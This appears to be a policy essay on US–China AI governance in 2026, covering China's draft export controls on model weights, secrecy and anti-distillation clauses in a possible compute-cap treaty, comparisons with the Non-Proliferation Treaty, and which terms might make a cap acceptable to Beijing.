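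That summer officials discussed much wider limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They asked about restricting foreigners' downloads of Chinese weights while letting them use the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the talks covered even unreleased models. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) says officials also considered making it an offence under the National Security Law of 2015 to steal or leak Chinese AI technology.

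China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and science ministry published a draft notice on 16 October, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026). It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Nobody may export a banned technology, and a restricted one needs a licence.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives the thresholds from the annex. The draft would restrict a large model if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public tests at the time of export. It would also restrict advanced agent systems, the design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below, and the technology of clusters with more than 10,000 chips. Models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" would face a complete ban.

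The compute threshold is the same as in the American rule and would probably cover few Chinese models by itself. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about a tenth of that much training compute. The size threshold covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and the top-ten test could cover an unusually good small model.

How a restricted model reaches foreign users matters a great deal. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026) report the answers China's Ministry of Commerce gave about revising its catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export.

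| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | No control |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Copy on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Copy installed on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| Online service, app or website | No control |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | No control |

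The draft is therefore strict mainly about weights that the developer wants to keep secret. If the developer publishes the same weights, it gets a licence automatically, and anyone can then pass the file on. The ministry would still hear about each release and could later require an ordinary licence without building a new system.

Only the duty to register is in force so far. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign buyer or license it for use abroad, and before a foreigner takes control of the technology's owner. Registration is not a licence, as Token Runner points out, but companies must report who will receive the technology, in which country and for what purpose.

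On 22 October a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had registered some of its models, but DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters. The announcement changed little for foreign users, who could already use DeepSeek's models (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026), but it showed that registration could take less than a week. The new duty to register has not visibly delayed a major Chinese release. Moonshot still met its November deadline for publishing K3.1 Pro's weights, even though the model is well above the size threshold.

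The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November and do not appear to have published a final list by early December, so the thresholds could still change. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told the CCTV-linked account that officials had changed some of the AI items after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The lawyers had reason to be polite about the process, but the ministry's change of position supports their account. In July it was discussing limits on foreign downloads, and by October it was offering automatic licences for open releases.

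### Controls that loosen only while the frontier moves

Both governments designed controls that stop covering older models. Under the Chinese top-ten test, a model below the fixed thresholds can be exported freely once ten better ones exist. In its question-and-answer text *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry also promises to remove outdated technology from the list. A solar company executive quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) described the approach as "fully opening up mature technologies while precisely safeguarding advanced ones". The American rule would similarly have stopped controlling closed models as open ones overtook them.

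If few better models appear under a compute cap, a model in the top ten on the day the cap takes effect may stay there. Even if neither government tightened its laws, they would then restrict that model's weights for years, rather than for months as in an open race.

### When Beijing might stop open releases

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) considers what might lead Beijing to stop the open releases that countries without leading developers rely on. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, wrote it in August, two months before the draft. President Xi Jinping had just called for openness in AI in a speech, which some observers took as a promise to keep weights open, but Webster points out that Xi went on to the need for security and control. He thinks the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. He expects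 it to curb releases only if risks that it cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the benefits to China's economy and reputation.

Publishing model weights wins Chinese companies attention abroad, undercuts American prices and helps start-ups attract investors and staff. It also suits a country short of chips, because foreign users run the models on their own machines. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* adds that developers around the world improve the models, which partly offsets American chip controls.

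Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban. Chinese internet users have to identify themselves at several stages, the authorities watch the large platforms closely, and the strongest open models can require millions of dollars of hardware. Hacking is a more plausible reason. If criminals used a Chinese model to cause a disaster, China might face blame as it did over Covid. But Chinese systems were already vulnerable to foreign hackers, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. Proof that a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen might also alarm the leadership, though officials could respond by making developers remove the relevant knowledge from the training data.

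The October draft fits this account well. It would ban the export of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code, restrict technology that helps find software flaws, and let nearly all open releases through. Companies may also stop publishing weights for commercial reasons, without any order from Beijing. Alibaba kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, but returned to open weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8. It now seeks a share of the revenue when other companies run them.

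Webster's last point is that China can wait. Its open models are about six months behind the leading American models, so American companies will probably meet any new danger first. Under a compute cap, Chinese developers might catch up with the frontier, and their government would then lose this early warning. But there would also be fewer new dangers, because nobody could lawfully train a much larger model. On balance, a cap might make Beijing more willing to allow publication, unless the treaty prohibited it.

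### Secrecy clauses in a compute cap

The United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, AsiaOne reports, where they could discuss such a prohibition. A cap needs clauses against copying if it is meant to keep existing models away from terrorists or hostile governments, since copying would defeat that purpose. If the cap is meant only to stop anyone from training a more dangerous model than those already in use, a copy does no direct harm, because it is no more capable than the original.

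Copying can also undermine the narrower purpose indirectly. A state could use a stolen model to help design a forbidden successor. Distillation lets a developer build a better model than the compute used to train it would normally allow, so a cap that counts only the new model's compute misses the compute used to train the model it learned from.

A treaty could require owners to guard their weights to an agreed standard, perhaps RAND's SL5. MIRI's draft treaty does not require this. Even if the same rule applied to every owner, it would affect the leader most, because the leader's weights are the most worth stealing. If the clause cut the yearly chance of theft from one in five to one in twenty, as in the earlier example, it would restore most of the freeze that theft had undone.

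It would also be awkward to enforce. An inspector who learns enough about a data centre's defences to certify them also learns a good deal about how to defeat them. American companies would be reluctant to give Chinese inspectors that knowledge, and China would have little reason to trust an American certificate.

A limit on publication would be easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has put its weights online. It would barely affect the leading American developers. Chinese developers could still use their own unpublished models but would lose much of their influence abroad. Countries such as India and South Africa would lose the most, since they could no longer download new models that they cannot train themselves. The clause would do more to preserve an American and Chinese lead over everyone else than an American lead over China.

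Drafters could soften a publication limit by giving it an end date. The date would have to be fixed in advance, because a cap might prevent better models from being built, and a rule that released models only once better ones existed might then never release any. Merely permitting publication would not help a trailing power much, because the owner of the best model would still prefer to sell access. Only a duty to publish, say three years after the cap took effect, would end the leader's advantage in weights on a known day. But nobody can recall a published model, so the parties would have to commit to the date three years ahead without knowing whether their defences would be ready.

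Distillation is the hardest route to regulate by treaty. The parties could require companies to check their customers' identities, which would mostly protect the leader's models. They could also count part of the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. Suppose that the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, that the teacher took 10²⁶, and that training the student takes 2 × 10²². If the treaty counted just 1 per cent of the teacher's compute, the student's total would be

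2 × 10²² + 0.01 × 10²⁶ = 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is over the cap. The leader could no longer distil small, cheap versions of its old models either, but it could keep using the old models themselves. The trailing power would lose its main lawful way of learning from them. Inspectors would also have to prove that a set of training data came from another company's model, which is difficult once someone has rewritten it and mixed it with other text.

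Each of these clauses makes premise 3 of the argument for a frozen lead more accurate, because each removes a way for the trailing power to get the capability without training a model itself. Drafters cannot avoid this with better wording, because a clause that keeps a dangerous model from terrorists also keeps it from a rival state, unless the treaty gives that state the model some other way.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

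Secrecy clauses would make a compute cap resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping other states make them, and it requires all other parties to renounce them. A low cap that spared existing models and banned their transfer would divide states in a similar way, even if the text named no country. States whose developers already had a model above the cap could keep it, and nobody else could train, buy or download one.

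China tested its first bomb early enough for the Non-Proliferation Treaty to recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state, and it joined the treaty in 1992. India tested too late to qualify and has never joined. An AI treaty might well divide the two countries in the same way. China has strong models of its own, so it would lack only the best American ones, while India would lack nearly all strong models. Winter-Levy's club of American allies also leaves India out.

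China's draft controls would weaken any objection it made in principle to secrecy, because they show that Beijing is also prepared to withhold advanced weights. Its diplomats could reply that China lets companies publish even restricted models under automatic licences, while the leading American companies publish nothing comparable. The CCTV-linked account has already drawn this contrast between the draft and the Diffusion rule.

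In return for its unequal duties, the nuclear treaty recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, promises wide exchange of the technology, and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The obvious equivalent for AI is access to closed models as a service, for medicine, industry or research. Such access is worth little without a guarantee. Under the order of June 2026, one letter from an American minister cut off foreign customers from two leading models within hours. A state that had given up training and copying would want something firmer, such as copies running in sealed hardware on its own territory.

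Other countries would also distrust a promise that the leader will eventually share or delete its models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. Miotti's draft treaty avoids much of this problem because it bans existing models and so gives no current owner a legal advantage.

Policing the division would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is hard to hide, and international inspectors can measure a country's uranium and plutonium and look for missing material, but they have no comparable way to count copies of a file. A state that had stolen the leader's weights before the cut-off date would already have what the treaty denied it, though it could not say so without admitting the theft. Secrecy clauses would then restrict that state less than the states that had obeyed the rules.

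## Whether easier copying answers a trailing power's objection to caps

China would be unlikely to admit that it had accepted a compute cap because it expected to copy American models. It could still reason that way in private, and there is a good case for doing so.

### A small concession or an unsafe bet

When China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, it had conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand. It accepted that disadvantage even though the American test record had taken 47 years to build and there was no public evidence that anyone had copied it. Under a compute cap, China would concede a lead of months, and much of that lead is in files that one disloyal employee could publish overnight. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap narrowed from 12–14 months to about two or three while Washington was tightening its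 export controls. The later estimate is probably too low, because Chinese models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones, but even six or seven months is little compared with decades of nuclear test data.

Several unlikely ways of getting a copy also add up. Suppose that in any year there is a 10 per cent chance that China steals the best American model, a 5 per cent chance that somebody leaks it and a 5 per cent chance that an American company publishes one as good. If these chances are independent, China gets nothing in a given year with a probability of

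0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.812

Under the low cap in the earlier example, China would need 4.2 years to match that model by permitted training. It would have about a 58 per cent chance (1 − 0.812⁴·²) of getting a copy before then. A copy would also stay useful for years.

A government should still not sign a treaty on that basis. The same calculation leaves a 42 per cent chance of getting nothing, and defence ministries plan for bad outcomes. The United States could also change the odds by asking for secrecy clauses before signing, then using the time the cap frees to improve security. China would give up large training runs on the first day, in front of inspectors, in return for something that might never arrive. In 1963 it refused to rely even on the nuclear shield offered by its ally, the Soviet Union.

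Copying is also least dependable when China would need it most, under a low cap that exempts existing models, because the United States would then have strong reason to guard its weights closely. Under a high cap, Chinese companies would hardly need a copy. The prospect of copying is therefore a poor reason for China to sign, but it does change which of China's objections matter.

### What Chinese officials have said

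No Chinese official appears to have commented publicly on a cap on training compute. Anyone predicting Beijing's response has to infer it from statements about AI in general and from the Chinese reaction in September 2026, when the heads of American AI companies called for a slowdown.

China's general position on AI could support either answer. In his Shanghai speech of 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for open source and sharing, and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. But he also wanted governments to "forestall loss of control" and to agree on common rules, with an important role for the United Nations. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in *Xi Jinping Headlines World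 AI Conference*, published by the Stanford forum DigiChina, that this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. She thought it unclear whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it.

Xi also warned against a "new historical injustice" in AI, referring to developing countries that lack the technology. The phrase sounds like China's complaint of 1963, but India could use it against a cap more convincingly than China could.

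The commerce ministry was blunter on 9 September in its reply to American accusations about distillation. It accused the United States of seeking a "computing power monopoly" and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It offered talks on AI in the same statement.

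Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking the industry to slow down. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said this did not mean halting training, so it was not a compute cap. He thought a coordinated slowdown could preserve "the United States' lead in AI", and he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips from China and act against distillation. He predicted that such steps would together "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. People's Daily Online quoted this passage in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

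The Chinese response was hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported that the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof of American "technological hegemony", but those words are so close to the ministry's statement of 9 September that they may have been about distillation instead.

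Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms expert, came close to objecting that caps would freeze the American lead. He said that those who find it harder to stay ahead "want everyone else to slow down" (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Ma was talking about a plan whose author hoped to widen that lead. He might say the same of a cap that bound both countries equally, but that is only a guess.

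### Permanent inferiority

Copying weakens the objection that a cap would keep China behind for good. Stealing one model would close the gap in weights left by a low cap, and training on an archive of the leading model's answers would narrow it. Even without copying, the gap would be permanent only if the treaty also stopped research into better methods, as MIRI's draft would, or kept lowering the cap to cancel the gains from research.

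China's account of its progress also makes the objection harder to press. In July its commerce ministry cited the close release dates of Chinese and American models as evidence that Chinese companies did not depend on distillation, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). If Chinese companies have caught up by their own efforts, a cap at the frontier would not keep them behind for long. A low cap could, because those efforts included ever larger training runs.

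Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials saw the safety of large models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. China's view of test bans changed in a similar way between 1963 and 1996. If Lu is right, distillation may have made a cap easier to negotiate by narrowing China's technical gap with the United States before any talks began.

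### Hidden and exempted models

Easier copying again weakens the objection to exempted models that the leader sells to the public, because anyone who can buy a model's answers can train on them. It strengthens the objection to models that the leader keeps secret. Nobody can distil a model they cannot query, so only a thief or an insider could get it out. A developer could also hide a copy of a model it had promised to delete.

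A hidden model can do harm only when somebody runs it, and running it on a small scale takes few chips. In the earlier example, one H100 supports 20 agents, so a thousand chips would support 20,000 agents. A state with a million chips could run a thousand times as many. Inspectors looking for huge data centres might well miss a thousand chips, and 20,000 agents would still be very useful for hacking or weapons research. China would be right to worry about this, and so would the United States, since a stolen model is just as easy to hide.

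Amodei's evaluators might help, because they would have the same kind of access as employees and would examine training as well as finished models. That would give them a better chance than a visiting inspector of noticing an undeclared model. But METR, the evaluator he names as an example, is American, so China would have to trust it or send its own people.

### Unequal chips and breakout

Easier copying leaves the trailing power's objection to caps as strong as before and makes it more prominent. If two states hold the same weights, they differ mainly in how many copies each can run and how quickly each could train a forbidden model if the agreement collapsed.

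Chinese executives already name chips as their main problem. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, saying in 2024 that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, expected tighter controls to widen the gap in AI adoption, at least in the short term. An analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* projects that Huawei's output will fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 to 2 per cent in 2027. The commerce ministry's complaint about a "computing power monopoly" suggests that Beijing sees the problem the same way.

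China may also distrust a compute cap because of where the idea comes from. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* names "compute governance", the theory that governments can control AI by controlling the computing power it needs, as one of two main sources of the American export controls on AI. A cap applies the same theory, so a Chinese official who has spent years under those controls could reasonably suspect that it was an extension of them.

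Still, the objection is a better reason to ask for something in return for accepting a cap than to refuse one. Without a cap, American companies can use their extra chips to train larger models as well as to run more copies.

### Rules against copying as a second denial

Easy copying strengthens this objection more than any other, because nobody would need secrecy clauses if models were hard to copy. Under those clauses, a trailing power that had agreed not to train a better model would also have to agree not to obtain one.

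One Chinese response to Amodei's essay shows how China might react to a clause on weight security. The Global Times commentary *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) listed three measures of "containment" in the essay: the ban on chip sales, the campaign against distillation, and the protection of large models' weights from theft and hacking. Remarkably, a state newspaper was describing a company's protection against theft as an act against China. The commentary is a polemic and not government policy, but a Chinese negotiator who accepted such a clause might have to defend it against this kind of criticism at home.

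Beijing would probably distinguish between theft and distillation. It could accept a rule against theft without contradicting itself, because no government claims a right to steal and China's draft export controls show that it wants to protect its own advanced weights. But its commerce ministry openly defends distillation. The ministry threatened countermeasures against unilateral American sanctions, whereas a treaty clause would need China's consent. Even so, a clause against distillation would require China to give up a practice it has publicly called legitimate, and would mostly protect American models.

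### Inspection as a cover for spying

Easier copying strengthens this objection for both powers. The Soviet Union resisted on-site inspections in the test ban talks partly because it regarded them as espionage. An inspector at an AI company might leave with a copy of the model, whereas no test ban inspector could have carried off a warhead. MIRI's draft would bar inspectors from carrying storage devices, but it cannot stop them from remembering the training methods they see.

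The United States has more to lose in weights and methods, but China keeps secret how many smuggled chips it has and where they are. A treaty inspector who counted the chips in Chinese data centres would reveal what American customs investigators have failed for years to find out, and Washington could use that information to close the smuggling routes. China would probably want a guarantee against that before it let anyone in.

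Some inspections reveal much less. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use without seeing any code. From that they could work out the most training that could take place there, but not whether the chips were training a model or running one. China already admits international inspectors to some civilian nuclear plants, so it is unlikely to be objecting on principle.

### The American fear of copying under a cap

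Many Americans fear that a cap would stop their own companies while China kept copying them. President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

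In July, the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington-area research group, published a fuller argument, Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Dodge and Hochberg argue that China is behind in models and hardware and so gains when everyone else slows down. They expect China to cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey, and they consider verification almost impossible. They want the United States instead to move as fast as it can and to deny China chips, software and skilled people. They disclose that Claude wrote most of the section containing their case on verification and denial, with their editing, though that does not make the argument wrong.

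Dodge and Hochberg claim that slowing down favours China, but they do not say which cap they mean. The claim is true of a high cap, where American companies reach the ceiling first and Chinese ones catch up. China then gains equality in training, not a lead. A low cap that exempts existing models favours the United States. American and Chinese critics can therefore both be right that a cap would favour the other side, if they have different caps in mind.

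China could turn equality into a lead only by cheating, which would be difficult on a large scale. The 10²⁷ FLOP run in the earlier example needs 160,000 H100s for about 73 days. By Epoch AI's median figures, those chips would represent about 8 per cent of all China's AI compute. They alone would draw up to 112 megawatts, at up to 700 watts each. Dodge and Hochberg write that computing time, weights and talent are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". They are right about weights and talent, and that nobody can tell a harmless use of a model from a harmful one by inspecting the hardware. But they are too pessimistic about very large training runs, which are what a compute cap limits. The uncertainty over smuggled chips does support their view, because inspectors can only watch the chips they know about.

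They may also be right that an American company would find it harder to cheat than a Chinese one, because its staff can go to the press or the courts. But Beijing has so much power over its companies that it could also make them obey. It is harder to judge whether it would want to. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation, but MIRI wants a treaty, so it has a reason to take them at face value. Dodge and Hochberg would read the same statements as bait. Their historical evidence is Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record. They do not discuss the test bans, even though no recognised nuclear power has announced a test since 1996.

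Denying China chips has worked less well than Dodge and Hochberg hope. They cite estimates that the American advantage at key points in the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years, but they also describe smuggled servers and Chinese customers renting banned chips through cloud services. The controls have kept China short of chips, but its models are not far behind. The controls also cannot prevent the theft of model weights, so copying would continue under the policy Dodge and Hochberg prefer.

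A cap would, however, take away the leader's ability to stay ahead of the copies. That would be a real loss for the United States, but it would still have seven to nine times as much computing power to run its models. The comparison should also be with a cap that binds both countries, since few people propose that the United States stop alone. Astral Codex Ten points out that even the campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would sign too.

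### Terms that might make a cap acceptable

If copying does not answer China's objections, the United States would have to offer China something that does. Every plausible offer would reduce the US lead.

An agreement on caps could guarantee China access to the exempted American models, perhaps on sealed hardware inside China that no American official could switch off. This would partly answer the objection that a cap makes China permanently inferior. It would also make a rule against theft easier for China to accept, because China would have a lawful way to use the models. The main drawback for the United States is that China could also use this access for distillation. If the guarantee covered a billion tokens a day, China could collect the 32 billion tokens of the earlier distillation example in 32 days. The United States would also lose the power to cut China off in a crisis. China would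 have to enter its questions into machines built by its rival, and might withhold anything sensitive.

The parties could instead retire the exempted models by an agreed date. This would answer the objection to them, but American companies would lose the products that earn their revenue, and their customers would have to go back to weaker ones. The worry about hidden copies would also remain.

It might be easier to let China train one model, under inspection, that is as good as the best exempted American one. The allowance would have to be smaller than the compute the Americans had used, because methods improve. If the American model took C operations, efficiency grows by a factor of g a year and t years have passed, the allowance should be C / gᵗ. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, a threefold yearly gain and a delay of two years, that comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States would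 lose its lead in weights, but the new model would not be much more capable than those that already existed. However, other countries would demand the same right, and each new model would also have to be guarded.

None of these terms would give China more computing power. To do that, the treaty would have to limit the chips that run models, for example by restricting new data centres. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries agree on how many gigawatts of data centres each may add. The effect on China's position depends on how negotiators set the limit. Suppose the United States starts with nine units of computing power and China with one.

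| Rule for the next three years | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adds any | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Both double | 18 | 2 | 9 to 1 |
| Each adds one unit a year | 12 | 4 | 3 to 1 |
| Only China adds one unit a year | 9 | 4 | 2.25 to 1 |

A freeze or an equal percentage would preserve the American advantage in chips, and China could fairly call it another frozen lead. Equal additions would shrink the advantage quickly, but the United States would have to give up almost all of its potential growth. Without a cap, its nine units would become more than 300 in three years if its computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has since 2022. China might also be unable to make a unit a year, and would then need to buy foreign chips to use its allowance.

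That would mean relaxing the export controls, which American supporters of a slowdown want to keep. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". His position is consistent, because more chips would help China if the agreement broke down. But copying does least to answer the objection that China has fewer chips, and he offers China nothing to address it.

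Inspection would need concessions too. The United States could promise not to use what inspectors learned against smugglers, or to accept every chip that China declared by a certain date. Either promise would reward years of smuggling and anger the officials who had tried to stop it. Without one, China would have a strong reason not to declare its smuggled chips, the ones inspectors would most need to find.

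The two governments can prepare for inspections before they agree on any of this. In September they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP recommends that Washington also use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. This would demand little of the United States, and it would show whether China will accept inspectors before either country has given anything up.
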